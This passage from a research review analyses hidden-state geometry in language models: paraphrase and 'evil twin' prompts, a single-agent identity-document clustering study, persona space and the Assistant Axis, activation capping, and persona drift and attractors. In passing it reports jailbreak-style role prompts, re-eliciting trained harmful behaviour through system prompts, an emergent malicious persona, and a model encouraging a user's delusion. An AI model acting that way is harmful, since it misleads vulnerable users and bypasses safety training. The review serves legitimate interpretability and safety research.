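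Hoche and colleagues also trained a separate encoder on pairs of right and wrong answers. It processed each answer together with the question and gave the same 491 pairs an average similarity of 0.350. A general sentence encoder had a similar weakness to the hidden states. In another set, it gave 0.91 to pairs that differed only in the key fact, such as whether Charles Darwin or Alfred Wallace wrote *The Origin of Species*. After training, it gave them 0.45. Whether two texts look close therefore depends on what developers trained the measure to detect.

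### How often close questions get opposite answers

Examples like these show that closeness can mislead, but not how often. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that MedGemma-4B, a model that answers questions about medical images, answered the two questions differently in only 0.16% of the paraphrase pairs in a standard test set. To study why this happened, the researchers had to build a separate collection of such pairs, each with one image and two questions that an embedding measure rated as equivalent but that got opposite yes-or-no answers.

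The low rate suggests that this model usually gives equivalent questions the same answer. It may make the model look better than it is, because a system that said "yes" to nearly everything would also be consistent. Even so, a collection of only failures can't show that failures are common.

*Hallucination-R1* (2026) compares paraphrases that kept the model's answer correct with paraphrases that made it wrong. It measures the distance between embeddings of the questions, and then between embeddings of each question together with its answer. With the answers included, the paraphrases that made the answer wrong were further from the original. This result is partly circular, since a different answer changes the text being embedded. A layer-by-layer example is more informative. As the original question passed through the later layers, the first token of the correct answer became more strongly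 favoured relative to that of the wrong one. For the paraphrase, the shift was towards the wrong answer. In that example, the late layers amplified a difference between two questions with the same meaning.

### Different prompts with the same effect

The converse also fails, since prompts that look nothing alike can get nearly the same replies. Melamed and McCabe (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, replaced ordinary prompts with strings that people can't read but that lead a model to behave similarly. To find such a twin, one can sample replies to the original prompt and search for another prompt that makes those replies as likely as possible. Let P be the distribution of replies to the original prompt and Q the distribution of replies to its twin. Then

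D(P‖Q) = E[log P] − E[log Q],

where both averages are over replies drawn from P. The first term doesn't depend on the twin, so making the original's replies more likely under Q is the same as reducing the KL divergence. The search has no reason to prefer readable text, or hidden states like those of the original. Twins found on one model also worked on others, so they don't depend entirely on the quirks of a single set of weights.

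Kervadec and colleagues examined what happens inside the model when it processes similar garbled prompts. One procedure, meant to make the model name a place's continent, produced the place's name followed by "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough". Such prompts worked better than readable ones, averaging 46.1% accuracy in OPT-1.3b, compared with 28.8% for human-written templates.

The garbled prompts activated different parts of the model. On a scale from 0 to 100, the overlap in active units was between 33 and 66 for prompts of the same type and between 13 and 26 for prompts of different types. Overlap was also only weakly related to agreement between human and garbled prompts, with a correlation of 0.01 in the smaller model and 0.13 in the larger one, compared with at least 0.60 among the human paraphrases. Some of this drop may be statistical, because when overlap is low for every pair, it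 varies little, which can weaken the correlation.

Kervadec and colleagues describe related work in which researchers tuned the input vectors directly instead of choosing words. The researchers could get the model to perform a task well while keeping these vectors close to the embeddings of any text they chose, including unrelated text. Closeness at the input therefore doesn't determine the model's behaviour either.

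Two prompts that get the same reply may also get different replies after the same edit. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) describes an earlier study that shuffled the tokens of natural prompts and of garbled prompts with the same effect. Depending on the model family, the garbled prompts were more robust to shuffling than the natural ones, less robust or about equally robust.

### Which differences affect the output

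All these results are compatible because the later layers don't give every part of a hidden state equal weight. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that states close in Euclidean distance can give very different token probabilities, and the reverse. The mathematics is simplest at the final layer, where the score of token a is the product of its row wₐ in the output matrix with the hidden state h. If a small vector δ is added to h, the KL divergence between the old and new probabilities is approximately

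½ Var(wₐ · δ),

half the variance of the changes in score, with each token weighted by its probability. Raising every score by 5 has no effect because the variance is zero. If two tokens have probabilities of 50% each and δ raises the score of one by 0.2, the divergence is about 0.005. If the first token already has 99.9% of the probability, the same change gives a divergence about 250 times smaller. The same displacement therefore matters much more when the model is undecided.

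At an earlier layer, the divergence also depends on how the remaining layers transform δ. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (Picozzi, 2026), a single-author preprint, combines the two steps in a matrix G, so that the divergence is approximately ½ δᵀGδ. In 99 tests on 11 models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the median ratio of measured to predicted change was 1.000, and the measured change was always within about 22% of the prediction. The tests used deliberately small changes to the state, so they confirm the formula near a given state but not for two prompts whose states lie far apart.

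G assigns very different weights to different directions. If one direction has a weight of 4 and another has a weight of 0.0004, a step of length 0.1 in the first has the same effect as a step of length 10 in the second. *FishBack* (2026), which uses the same matrix for steering, calls it "highly anisotropic" for this reason. But no sharp line separates the directions that matter from those that don't. For the output matrix, Picozzi found that the effect fell roughly in inverse proportion to a direction's rank, so the 50th strongest direction had about a fifth of the effect of the 10th.

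Ordinary distance also depends on coordinates that the model's behaviour doesn't fix. In principle, one could stretch the hidden states in some directions and adjust the next layer's weights to compensate, which would change the distances but leave every reply the same. Picozzi gave ten separately trained models the same texts and ranked pairs of texts by similarity for each model. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 when he compared next-token probabilities, but only 0.62 when he compared hidden states from the middle layers. Models can thus agree fairly well on what comes next while arranging the texts differently in their middle layers.

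A simple calculation shows how weak a guide total distance could be. Imagine hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, of which the later layers use only 40. If two wordings differ by independent random amounts of the same typical size in every coordinate, the squared distance has a correlation of only

√(40/4096) ≈ 0.1

with the squared difference in the 40 coordinates that matter. Fu and Barez, and Kervadec and colleagues, found stronger correlations than this, though with quality and agreement instead of next-token probabilities. One likely reason is that a heavier rewording moves a state further in most directions at once, including the important ones. Distance is then a usable, if rough, guide among ordinary paraphrases. A search for garbled prompts breaks this connection because it leaves differences that don't affect the reply free to grow.

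Measuring distance with G would remove much of the irrelevant variation, but only for the next token.

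## Seven rewritings of one agent's identity document

Most of the prompts compared so far were questions or short instructions. Someone who wants a persona back is more likely to paste in a description of it, perhaps reworded. In *Identity as Attractor*, Vasilenko (2026) tested whether a completely rewritten description reaches the same region of latent space as the original.

The identity document belongs to YAR, an agent that runs on a language model and keeps a memory between conversations. It has 609 words (1,631 tokens), nearly all in Russian, and covers the agent's core drives, a procedure for reflecting on each message, six levels of memory, a profile of the user, and commands in JSON. Vasilenko, an independent researcher, built the agent and had a stake in the outcome. YAR's web page already described the document as "coordinates in the model's activation space" while the experiment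 was still in preparation.

The test used seven new versions, written by hand without a language model. They kept all the content but changed the sentences, section names and layout. Seven control documents in the same format described other agents, including a financial analyst, a legal advisor and a fitness coach, that served other users. Vasilenko ran every document through Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Google's open-weight Gemma 2 9B Instruct. At layers 8, 16 and 24, he averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in each document and measured the cosine distances between these averages.

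### How close the rewritings came

| Model | Layer | Mean distance among the eight YAR versions | Mean distance from these to the controls | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.0106 | 0.0260 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 | 0.0121 | 0.0329 | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24 | 0.0070 | 0.0221 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8 | 0.0035 | 0.0107 | 3.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 0.0032 | 0.0082 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24 | 0.0027 | 0.0075 | 2.8 |

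In both models, the versions of YAR's document were about three times closer to each other than to the controls. At layers 8 and 24 of Llama, even the two least similar versions were closer to each other than any version was to any control.

The controls were also close, however. At layer 24 of Llama, the two mean distances correspond to angles of about 7 and 12 degrees, while an empty prompt was 0.762 from the centre of the YAR versions. A boundary at a distance of 0.03 would put nearly all the controls in the same region as YAR. Part of this closeness probably comes from the shared direction. *From Associations to Activations* (2026), a study of word meanings, subtracts the average state, but Vasilenko does not report doing so.

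The original document was further from its rewritings than they were from each other. At layer 24 of Llama, the overall mean distance was 0.0070, but the mean among the seven rewritings alone was 0.0061. This implies that the original was about 0.010 from its rewritings on average, or roughly 60% further than they were from each other. The rewritings may share habits of style that the original lacks, and the paraphrases of Fu and Barez may have had the same problem.

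The distances between the versions fell from layer 8 to layer 24, which Vasilenko takes as a sign that the versions converge on an attractor, like the concept attractors of Chytas and Singh. But their distances to the controls also fell. Relative to the controls, the versions drew closer together with depth in Llama but not in Gemma. He didn't test whether a displaced state would return, and he accepts that his data show a cluster but don't prove that anything pulls the documents towards it.

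### What the statistics can support

The reported p-values are as small as 10⁻³⁷, but the calculation assumes that the distances are independent measurements. The 28 distances among the YAR versions come from only eight documents, so one oddly worded version would affect seven of the distances. A sounder test would shuffle the labels of whole documents and count how often a random grouping separates the distances as well as the true one. Fifteen documents can be split into groups of eight and seven in 6,435 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.00016. The distances separate so cleanly that the true grouping would probably rank at or near the top. The result is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, though the evidence is far weaker than 10⁻³⁷ suggests.

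The effect sizes have a different problem. Cohen's d, the usual measure, is

d = (m₂ − m₁)/s,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two mean distances and s is the typical standard deviation within each group. At layer 8 of Llama, the standard deviations are 0.0032 and 0.0036, which gives

d ≈ (0.0260 − 0.0106)/0.0035 ≈ 4.4.

On the experiment's web page, Vasilenko gives an effect size of 1.912. Dividing the difference between the group means by the standard deviation of all 84 distances produces almost exactly that number. This method understates the effect because that standard deviation includes the gap between the groups. With 28 distances in one group and 56 in the other, the result cannot exceed about 2.1, however large the gap.

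The error affects one of his conclusions. After cutting the documents to their first 512 tokens, he reported an effect size of 3.09 at layer 8 and concluded that shortening them had amplified the effect. Since 3.09 is above the ceiling of 2.1, it must come from a different formula. If he used the usual formula, 3.09 should be compared with 4.4, and shortening the documents weakened the effect.

The study tested only one identity document, chosen by the person who built the agent, and better statistics would not change that. The Gemma run used the same texts, and no independent replication or published reply seems to have appeared. Vasilenko committed his plan to a public code repository before collecting data, although according to YAR's page it was to be registered with the Open Science Framework, an outside registry.

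### Layout and other agents

To test whether the documents clustered because of their layout, with the same headings and commands, Vasilenko first gave the seven controls YAR's JSON commands. This brought them closer to the YAR versions by only 0.0009 in Llama and 0.0004 in Gemma. He then wrote three stricter controls, for an accountant, a teacher and a fitness coach. These had the same eleven sections, headings and commands as YAR's document and were almost the same length. At layer 24 of Llama, they were 0.0182 from the YAR versions, still well above 0.0070.

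Layout therefore can't explain the whole gap, but it matters more in Llama than Vasilenko's estimate of about 15% suggests. The stricter controls narrowed the gap by 26% at layer 24 (0.0039 of 0.0151) and by 34% at layer 16. Vasilenko seems to have divided the reduction by the full distance to the controls instead of by the gap. In Gemma, the stricter controls made almost no difference at layer 24.

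Vasilenko also tested whether the clustering was unique to YAR's document. He compared seven rewritings of the description of one control, a financial analyst called Sigma. They clustered too, with a mean distance of 0.0084 at layer 24 of Llama, compared with 0.0070 for YAR. He concludes that rewritings of any coherent document form a cluster, so the main result is not specific to agents or identities.

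YAR's cluster was slightly tighter than Sigma's at every layer of both models, and Vasilenko suggests that a richer document leaves a more specific fingerprint. Length is a simpler explanation, because he gives Sigma's description as 146 words, a quarter of YAR's, and an average over fewer tokens varies more from one rewriting to the next. But that word count is hard to reconcile with the reported minimum of 1,386 tokens for all the controls. At YAR's rate of 2.7 tokens per word, 146 words would make only about 390 tokens.

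### A summary that came near without arriving

A short summary may not be enough to bring a persona back. Vasilenko's summary had five sentences and 88 words. In Llama, its distance from the centre of the YAR versions fell from 0.248 at layer 8 to 0.069 at layer 24, which is still about ten times the typical distance between two versions.

Vasilenko compared the summary with 30 random excerpts of similar length from the original document. The excerpts were further away in every case, averaging 0.359 at layer 24. One would expect this even if only vocabulary mattered, because the summary touches on the whole document while each excerpt covers about a seventh of it. An earlier excerpt was closer than the summary at layer 8, with a distance of 0.198. He calls it unrepresentative, but it lies more than eleven standard deviations below the mean of the other 30. He probably cut or processed it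 differently, and that difference changed the distance more than summarising did.

The excerpts show a larger problem with the measurement. Passages copied word for word from YAR's document were about 16 times further from its centre than complete documents about other agents were. Their short length alone may explain much of this distance. Vasilenko's averages include the first token, which has more weight in a shorter text. That token has an unusually large hidden state, which also dominated Cárdenas Piepereit's averages. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), this state points in almost the same direction whatever the text.

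Suppose the first token's state is 300 times as long as the average of the other tokens' states and at right angles to it. If that average has length 1, the first token adds a component of 300/1600, or 0.19, to the mean of a 1,600-token text and 1.25 to the mean of a 240-token text. The two texts would be at a cosine distance of about 0.24 even if their other tokens had identical averages. Texts of 1,600 and 1,400 tokens would be only 0.0003 apart. With these invented numbers, the first token barely affects comparisons between full documents but could keep any short summary outside the cluster.

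Adding text also moves the average hidden state. When Vasilenko put his own paper about the agent after the complete identity document, the distance from the centre at layer 24 of Llama rose from 0.006 to 0.083, several times the distance to a different agent. The added text left the hidden states of the identity document's own tokens unchanged, apart from rounding, so the model could still use everything it had computed about YAR when writing a reply. Distance between averages is therefore a poor measure of whether a persona is present in a longer prompt.

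The paper on its own was 0.268 away, compared with 0.347 for an unrelated paper on protein folding. Vasilenko sees this as a difference between knowing about an identity and operating as it. But a paper about YAR shares many of the document's terms, which could produce the same result.

### No difference at the last token

When Vasilenko used last-token states instead of averages, the effect disappeared. With the full documents, the mean distance at layer 8 of Llama was 0.234 between YAR versions and 0.238 between those versions and the controls. The difference was not significant at any layer. With the documents cut to 512 tokens, the distances were 0.761 and 0.747, so the versions were slightly further from each other than from other agents. At 256 tokens, the distances were 0.760 and 0.772.

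This result deserves as much weight as the clustering, because the first word of a reply depends directly on the last token's final state. Vasilenko's explanation is that this state mainly reflects what is likely to come next, while the meaning of a long document is spread over all its tokens. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) supports the first part. That part also fits the answers of Hoche and colleagues that differed in a key fact but ended in the same words. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) addresses the second part, arguing mathematically that averaging across tokens preserves the influence of early tokens better than compressing a whole text into one position.

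The explanation may still be incomplete, because Vasilenko read the states at the end of a document, where no reply was due. If a document ended with a closing bracket, the model would be predicting what follows a bracket. Cutting every version at its 512th token makes this worse, since one could stop in the middle of a word and another at a comma. This may be why the distances jumped from 0.23 to 0.76. The shortened documents therefore don't show what a last-token state can capture when the texts end in comparable places.

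The last-token state just before the reply can reflect a persona instruction. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to give harmful advice under a system prompt that called the model a "malicious, evil assistant". The 7-billion-parameter models behaved harmfully in 1.2% of replies without a system prompt and in 48.1% with the training prompt.

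The researchers then tried 18 system prompts. The closer a prompt brought the last-token state to its average during training, the more often the model gave harmful replies, with rank correlations of 0.89 in the smaller model and 0.77 in the larger. Text similarity between the prompts, measured with a separate embedding model, predicted the behaviour less well, with correlations of 0.67 and 0.51. Training had tied the behaviour to one prompt, and the researchers picked the layer with the highest correlation, so the link may be weaker in an ordinary chat model. Still, the result is evidence that a last-token state contains more than local wording.

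### Shared identity or shared words

Averaging may mostly capture a document's topic and vocabulary. All the YAR versions describe the same drives, memory system and user, so they probably share many words that the controls lack. The stricter controls don't rule this out, because they kept YAR's headings and commands but replaced its subject matter.

Vasilenko did not run a word-overlap baseline. A simple one would average the token embeddings before the first layer, which depends only on which tokens a text contains and how often. If the YAR versions were already three times closer to each other than to the controls at that point, the later layers would have added little. Kwon and colleagues did check several measures of word overlap, which predicted harmful replies only moderately well.

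Results from shorter texts suggest that word overlap could explain much of the clustering. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026) used pairs of sentences with nearly the same words. Some pairs were paraphrases and others were not, such as one about a train from Oslo to Bergen and one about a train from Bergen to Oslo. The two groups were matched for overlap, so counting shared words could not tell them apart. In models including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, the cosine similarity of averaged hidden states ranked a paraphrase above a non-paraphrase only 57% to 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the models read both sentences together, a probe on the last token reached about 90% or more in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 models with at least 1.5 billion parameters. The models could therefore compute whether two sentences meant the same thing, but the distance between separately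 processed sentences hardly showed it.

Averages do contain some meaning. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested whether a sentence was closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models, shared words caused errors at every depth, but averages generally did better than last-token states. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) reports that paraphrases have dissimilar states in the early layers and similar ones in the central layers, as expected if the model builds up a shared meaning. Vasilenko's data fit this pattern only partly. In Gemma, the ratio in the table is highest at layer 8, the earliest layer he measured, which is easier to explain by shared vocabulary than by shared meaning.

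A better control would describe a different character in YAR's own words, for instance by keeping the user, memory system and commands but reversing the priorities and manner. If the rewritings were still closer to the original than this control was, the average would reflect something more specific than subject matter.

### Twenty-five yes-or-no marks

Vasilenko's only test of behaviour used five Russian prompts, such as "Tell me about your priorities." He marked each reply yes or no on five criteria: continuity of memory, JSON commands, references to drives or priorities, reflection on its own thinking, and proactivity. Llama averaged 1.40 out of five with no document and 2.00 with the full document as its system prompt.

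He also steered the model without a document. He subtracted the centre of the controls from the centre of the YAR versions at layer 24, scaled the result to length 1, and added a multiple of it to the hidden states at that layer. The score was 1.80 when he multiplied the vector by 5, 1.40 at 10, 0.80 at 15, and 0.40 at 20, where the replies became incoherent.

With five prompts and five criteria, those averages represent 7, 10 and 9 yes marks out of 25. The full document added three marks, and the best of four steering strengths added two. With steering, continuity of memory rose from three replies to five, which can account for both added marks. JSON commands and proactivity stayed at zero. Differences this small could come from sampling or from how the scorer treated a few keywords, and Vasilenko calls the result directional.

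Gemma has no separate place for a system prompt, so he put the identity document before the user's message. Gemma's score fell from 1.20 (six marks) without the document to 0.80 (four marks) with it. He treats this as a failed set-up, but people do much the same thing when they paste a persona description into a chat.

Other work gives better evidence that averaged states contain something that affects a persona. Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, averaged model states on mathematics problems with and without a persona instruction, and found a set of directions that separated the two. Weakening those directions in Llama 3 8B Instruct significantly reduced five of six personas, including heavy emoji use and a frustrated tone, but did not significantly affect refusals.

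A model may reach similar hidden states and still write in a different manner. *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) replaced stored keys and values in different groups of layers to move a model towards another persona. Three of the replacements moved the hidden states about equally far towards that persona, but the share of distinct words in the replies ranged from 0.39 to 0.77.

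Vasilenko didn't have the models generate replies using any of the seven rewritings, so his experiment can't show whether a reworded identity document produces the same character as the original, even in the two models where the documents' averages were close.

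## Hundreds of role prompts mapped in persona space

Vasilenko measured the hidden states that one identity document produced and barely tested the replies. Lu and colleagues instead recorded the hidden states behind the replies themselves. They had three open-weight chat models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 characters and collected 1,200 replies for each. The resulting map shows where characters lie relative to each other, which is not quite the same as where prompts lie.

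### From a role prompt to a role vector

The roles range from an accountant and a reviewer to a ghost and a hive. Claude Sonnet 4 helped draw up the list and wrote five system prompts for each role. The models answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, including one about how they view people who take credit for others' work.

GPT-4.1-mini then sorted the replies into three groups. In the first, the model fully played the role. In the second, it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI. In the third, it didn't take on the role at all, and Lu and colleagues discarded those replies. If a role had at least ten replies in one of the first two groups, they averaged the middle-layer hidden states over all the tokens of those replies to get a role vector. A role could have two vectors, such as "fully robot" and "somewhat robot". They computed the default assistant's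 vector from replies to the same questions, asked with no system prompt or with a neutral one such as "Respond as yourself".

To find the main differences between roles, the researchers subtracted the mean of all the role vectors from each one and applied principal component analysis. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. They call the space these directions span "persona space".

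Role vectors describe replies rather than entry points, so they also reflect the words the model has already written. Lu and colleagues also passed the chat model's replies through the base version of Gemma, which has had no chat training. Although the base model only read the replies, its role vectors had cosine similarities above 0.99 with the chat model's. Part of this agreement may come from the shared direction, which the researchers do not report subtracting for this comparison. Even so, a role vector may largely describe text in that role's voice, regardless of which model wrote it.

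### The assistant at one end

A few directions account for most of the differences between role vectors. Explaining 70% of the variance takes 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama.

The first component runs from roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and trickster. The researchers measured how closely each role aligned with this component in each model, then correlated these values between models, because directions in different coordinate systems cannot be compared by angle. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. Later components agreed less, and Gemma's third component had almost nothing in common with the other two models'.

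The default assistant lies near one end of the first component. On a scale where the two most extreme roles are at 0 and 1, it is 0.03 from the nearer end. It is not extreme on the other nine of the top ten components, where it is between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end.

Sorting the replies may have helped produce this result. Lu and colleagues separated replies in which the model fully played the role from those in which it still called itself an AI, and they included vectors for both kinds of reply in the analysis. Qwen had 463 vectors from 275 roles, so at least 188 roles must have contributed both. These pairs add variation along the direction that separates the assistant from a character. But when they repeated the analysis with 240 traits, which they didn't divide this way, the first component again ran from assistant-like traits such as "conscientious" to unsuitable ones such as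 "flippant".

Most of the variation in ordinary conversation lies outside persona space. Lu and colleagues took 18,777 assistant replies from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, and found that the persona components explained 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the hidden states. They do not specify how many components they counted. If they counted all of them, the same number of random directions would explain about 5% to 10%, so persona is a substantial part of what varies. But two replies with the same position in persona space can still differ in most other ways, which the researchers suggest include content and syntax.

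### What averaging over five prompts hides

Each role vector combines the replies to all five prompts for that role, so it can't be used to measure how far apart two wordings of the role are in persona space. A user who rewords a persona prompt needs to know that distance.

Suppose that, along some direction, the variance between roles and the variance between prompts for a single role are both 1. Averaging over five prompts reduces the prompt variance to 0.2. Roles then account for 1/(1 + 0.2), or 83%, of the variance between role vectors, but only half of the variance between individual prompts. The averaged map would look orderly even though changing the prompt mattered as much as changing the role.

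Discarding the replies that missed the role also hides failures. A role vector can be based on as few as ten replies, less than 1% of the 1,200 collected. If it is based on 240, one prompt might have worked every time and the other four never, or each of the five might have worked a fifth of the time. The map shows one point for that role in either case.

The appendices don't report how the positions or success rates varied by prompt. The instructions for writing the five prompts ask for each to capture a different aspect of the role, so the prompts are not paraphrases. One could use the collected replies to compute a separate vector for each prompt, including the failures, and check whether two reviewer prompts lie closer together than a reviewer prompt and an evaluator prompt. Testing real paraphrases would require new replies.

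### Steering away from the assistant

For their other experiments, Lu and colleagues used a simpler direction, the Assistant Axis:

v = (average state of the default assistant) − (average of the "fully role-playing" vectors).

At the middle layer, its cosine similarity with the first component was above 0.71 in all three models. They recommend it over the first component because that component doesn't always have the same meaning. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of the three models, the default assistant was not at either end of the first component.

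To test whether this direction affects behaviour, they gave each model a system prompt for one of 50 assistant-like jobs and asked questions such as "Who are you?" while steering it away from the assistant. Without steering, Qwen in the role of an economist said that Alibaba had developed it, but with steering it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering made all three models more likely to drop their assistant identity. Qwen most often invented a human life and Gemma more often took on nonhuman characters, while Llama's replies were split evenly between the two. Under stronger steering, Gemma and Llama wrote mystical, theatrical prose.

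The axis therefore measures how far a model is from its default character much better than it identifies the character it has taken on. In an example from Lu and colleagues, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but a model was more likely to answer a harmful question after playing a demon. Across many roles in Qwen and the other models, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful replies was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for at most about a quarter of the variation. Someone trying to restore a particular persona could match its position on this axis exactly and still get a different one.

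### What moves a model during a conversation

Researchers had observed persona drift, the gradual loss of a character over a conversation, before anyone mapped persona space. Li and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 70B personas in system prompts and had it converse with itself. The model drifted significantly from its personas within eight rounds, which Li and colleagues attributed to it paying less and less attention to the system prompt. Lu and colleagues cite this work, as does *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026).

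Lu and colleagues instead studied drift from the default character. Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each played the user in conversations of up to 15 turns with each of the three models under study, which had no system prompt. There were four kinds of conversation, with 100 of each kind for every pairing.

Coding conversations kept the models close to the assistant. Conversations that resembled therapy or explored whether AI has an inner life moved them away from it, whichever model played the user. The models were usually stable when helping with writing, though Gemma drifted somewhat, perhaps because some users asked for a particular literary voice. When the researchers measured position along the first component instead of the axis, some therapy and philosophy conversations started further from the assistant, so part of the difference between the four kinds of conversation comes from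 the opening message rather than drift.

To see what drives these movements, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages into vectors with a separate embedding model and used the vectors to predict the position of the next reply. The messages explained 53% to 77% of the variance in position, but only about 10% of the variance in how far the model moved from its previous reply. They conclude that position depends more on the latest message than on where the model was before.

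This conclusion may be right, but the two percentages don't establish it. A message's vector also encodes whether the conversation is about coding or therapy, and the models' positions differed between the two. Messages could therefore predict position well even if changing a single message had little effect. The researchers also don't report how well the previous position predicts the next one.

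Messages could have a large effect despite the low figure for movement. Suppose position depended only on the latest message, and the message explained 65% of the variance in position. If the effects of successive messages were unrelated, the latest message would explain about 33% of the variance in movement. It would explain only about 12% if those effects had a correlation of 0.5, which is plausible within one conversation. The data are therefore consistent with a language model that has no tendency to stay where it is, though they don't rule out such a tendency.

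### Keeping activations within a range

Lu and colleagues also tested whether they could prevent drift by limiting how far the hidden states could move from the assistant. Their method, activation capping, changes a state h only if its position along the axis is below a threshold τ:

h ← h − v · min(h · v − τ, 0),

where v is the axis, scaled to length 1. With a threshold of 2, a state at −1 moves to 2, while a state at 5 stays where it is. Everything at right angles to the axis is unchanged.

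They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of positions in a sample of 912,000 replies, most of them from role and trait prompts. That threshold is close to the default assistant's average position. (The percentiles seem to count from the assistant's end, because the paper describes the 1st as stricter than the 25th.) Capping one layer was not enough. The best settings capped layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

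With these settings, harmful replies to role prompts designed to get around safety training fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop overall. The researchers chose the settings by comparing many combinations on these same evaluations, so the results may be slightly worse on new prompts.

The researchers also replayed some conversations that had gone wrong. In one, a user became convinced of a new theory of AI consciousness, and Qwen encouraged the delusion even after the user mentioned worried relatives. With capping, Qwen hedged and steered the user towards healthier behaviour. The replay reused the original user messages, but a real user would have reacted to the different replies.

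The capping results are good evidence that the axis affects how a model behaves. They don't show that the assistant's region is an attractor, because the intervention itself keeps the states in range. A cap would be less necessary if the model reliably returned to that range on its own.

### Two conditions for a basin

Beckmann and Butlin argue that some regions of persona space are basins of attraction rather than arbitrary patches of a smooth continuum. A region is a basin if the model tends to converge on it and resists leaving once there. They reserve the word "persona" for regions that also shape behaviour broadly across unrelated subjects. A model can play Charles Darwin, for example, without having a Darwin persona in this sense.

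Principal components can't show whether such basins exist, because even a smooth cloud of points has a first component. Testing for basins requires evidence of movement, and Beckmann and Butlin find some for three candidates.

They are most confident about the assistant. Training concentrates a model's behaviour around this character, and new conversations usually start there. Convergence, however, means that the model gets there from elsewhere. One of Lu and colleagues' conversations comes closer to showing this. A role prompt first moved Qwen far from the assistant, and a series of requests for explanations and practical advice then brought it back. By the end, it refused a harmful request in half of the runs, after complying with earlier ones. Lu and colleagues interpret this as an "Assistant attractor", but the model may simply have followed the latest messages, since requests like these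 produce assistant-like replies anyway.

The evidence that models resist leaving the assistant region is also mixed. Beckmann and Butlin point out that models leave it only under conversational pressure. But coding conversations, in which models stay there, push them to remain assistants. No experiment here compares the effort needed to leave the region with the effort needed to move equally far elsewhere in persona space.

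The second candidate is a malicious persona that can emerge when developers train a model on a narrow set of bad examples. Beckmann and Butlin cite Soligo and colleagues (2025), who found that training on bad medical advice and training on extreme sports shifted models in highly correlated directions. This differs from convergence during a conversation, because training changes the weights and a conversation doesn't. They also report more relevant evidence about leaving this region, from Ududec and colleagues (2026), who moved models into it through conversation alone and found it hard to steer them back.

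The third candidate is "Aura", the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the conscious-seeming entity that some users believe they have brought out in a chatbot. The main evidence that conversation can lead a model into an Aura basin is the same exchange about AI consciousness in which Qwen encouraged the user's delusion. Qwen stayed far from the assistant persona, but the user also stayed on the subject, so the exchange can't show what would have happened if the user had asked for help with an unrelated task.

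None of the three therefore clearly meets both conditions within a conversation. A more direct test would be to steer a model different distances away from a region, stop steering, continue with neutral messages, and measure whether it returns. Steering it the same distances in other directions would serve as a control. Researchers would also have to account for the replies the model wrote while it was being steered, since these would stay in the context and might sustain the new character.

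Beckmann and Butlin ran two small experiments on Qwen 3 32B. In the first, they replayed the conversation about consciousness and capped the hidden states only while the model wrote its replies. This kept the replies near the assistant persona but hardly changed the model's position along the axis while it read the user's messages. They suggest that during those messages the axis represents the user instead of the model's current persona. If so, the persona is not continuously active, and something has to restore it at the start of each reply.

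The second experiment tested whether that something was in the KV cache. The researchers left the conversation text unchanged but shifted the keys and values stored for the model's earlier replies towards the assistant, by about 15% at layers 32 to 47. Then they asked "who are you?" ten times with each version of the cache. The model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time with the original cache and a "language model" every time with the edited one. Over 12 further questions, its average score on a scale from 0 (assistant) to 9 (Aura) was 5.5 with the original cache and 2.1 with the edited one.

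The results come from one conversation in one model, and Beckmann and Butlin call them preliminary. But the results suggest that a persona can persist even if nothing about its region keeps the model there, because the states of its earlier replies, which a fresh context lacks, are still available.

### When two models talk to each other

Conversations between models allow a different test of convergence, because no human keeps bringing them back to a task. Ko and Geiping describe several earlier examples. Wang and colleagues (2025) had a model paraphrase a text and then repeatedly paraphrase its own output, and it ended up alternating between two versions. Anthropic (2025) reported that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbolic messages with a very small vocabulary, a pattern known as the "spiritual bliss"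 attractor.

Ko and Geiping's own experiment used 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. The two sides were either copies of the same model or two different models from a set of seven, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 and GPT-4.1 nano. The researchers used a sentence encoder to turn each reply into 384 numbers, then subtracted the average for its topic. Their "latent space" therefore represents the text of the replies rather than the models' hidden states.

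When copies of one model debated, their replies started in a shared area and gradually moved towards an area typical of that model. This also happened when both copies had a neutral role instead of opposing sides. Repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places.

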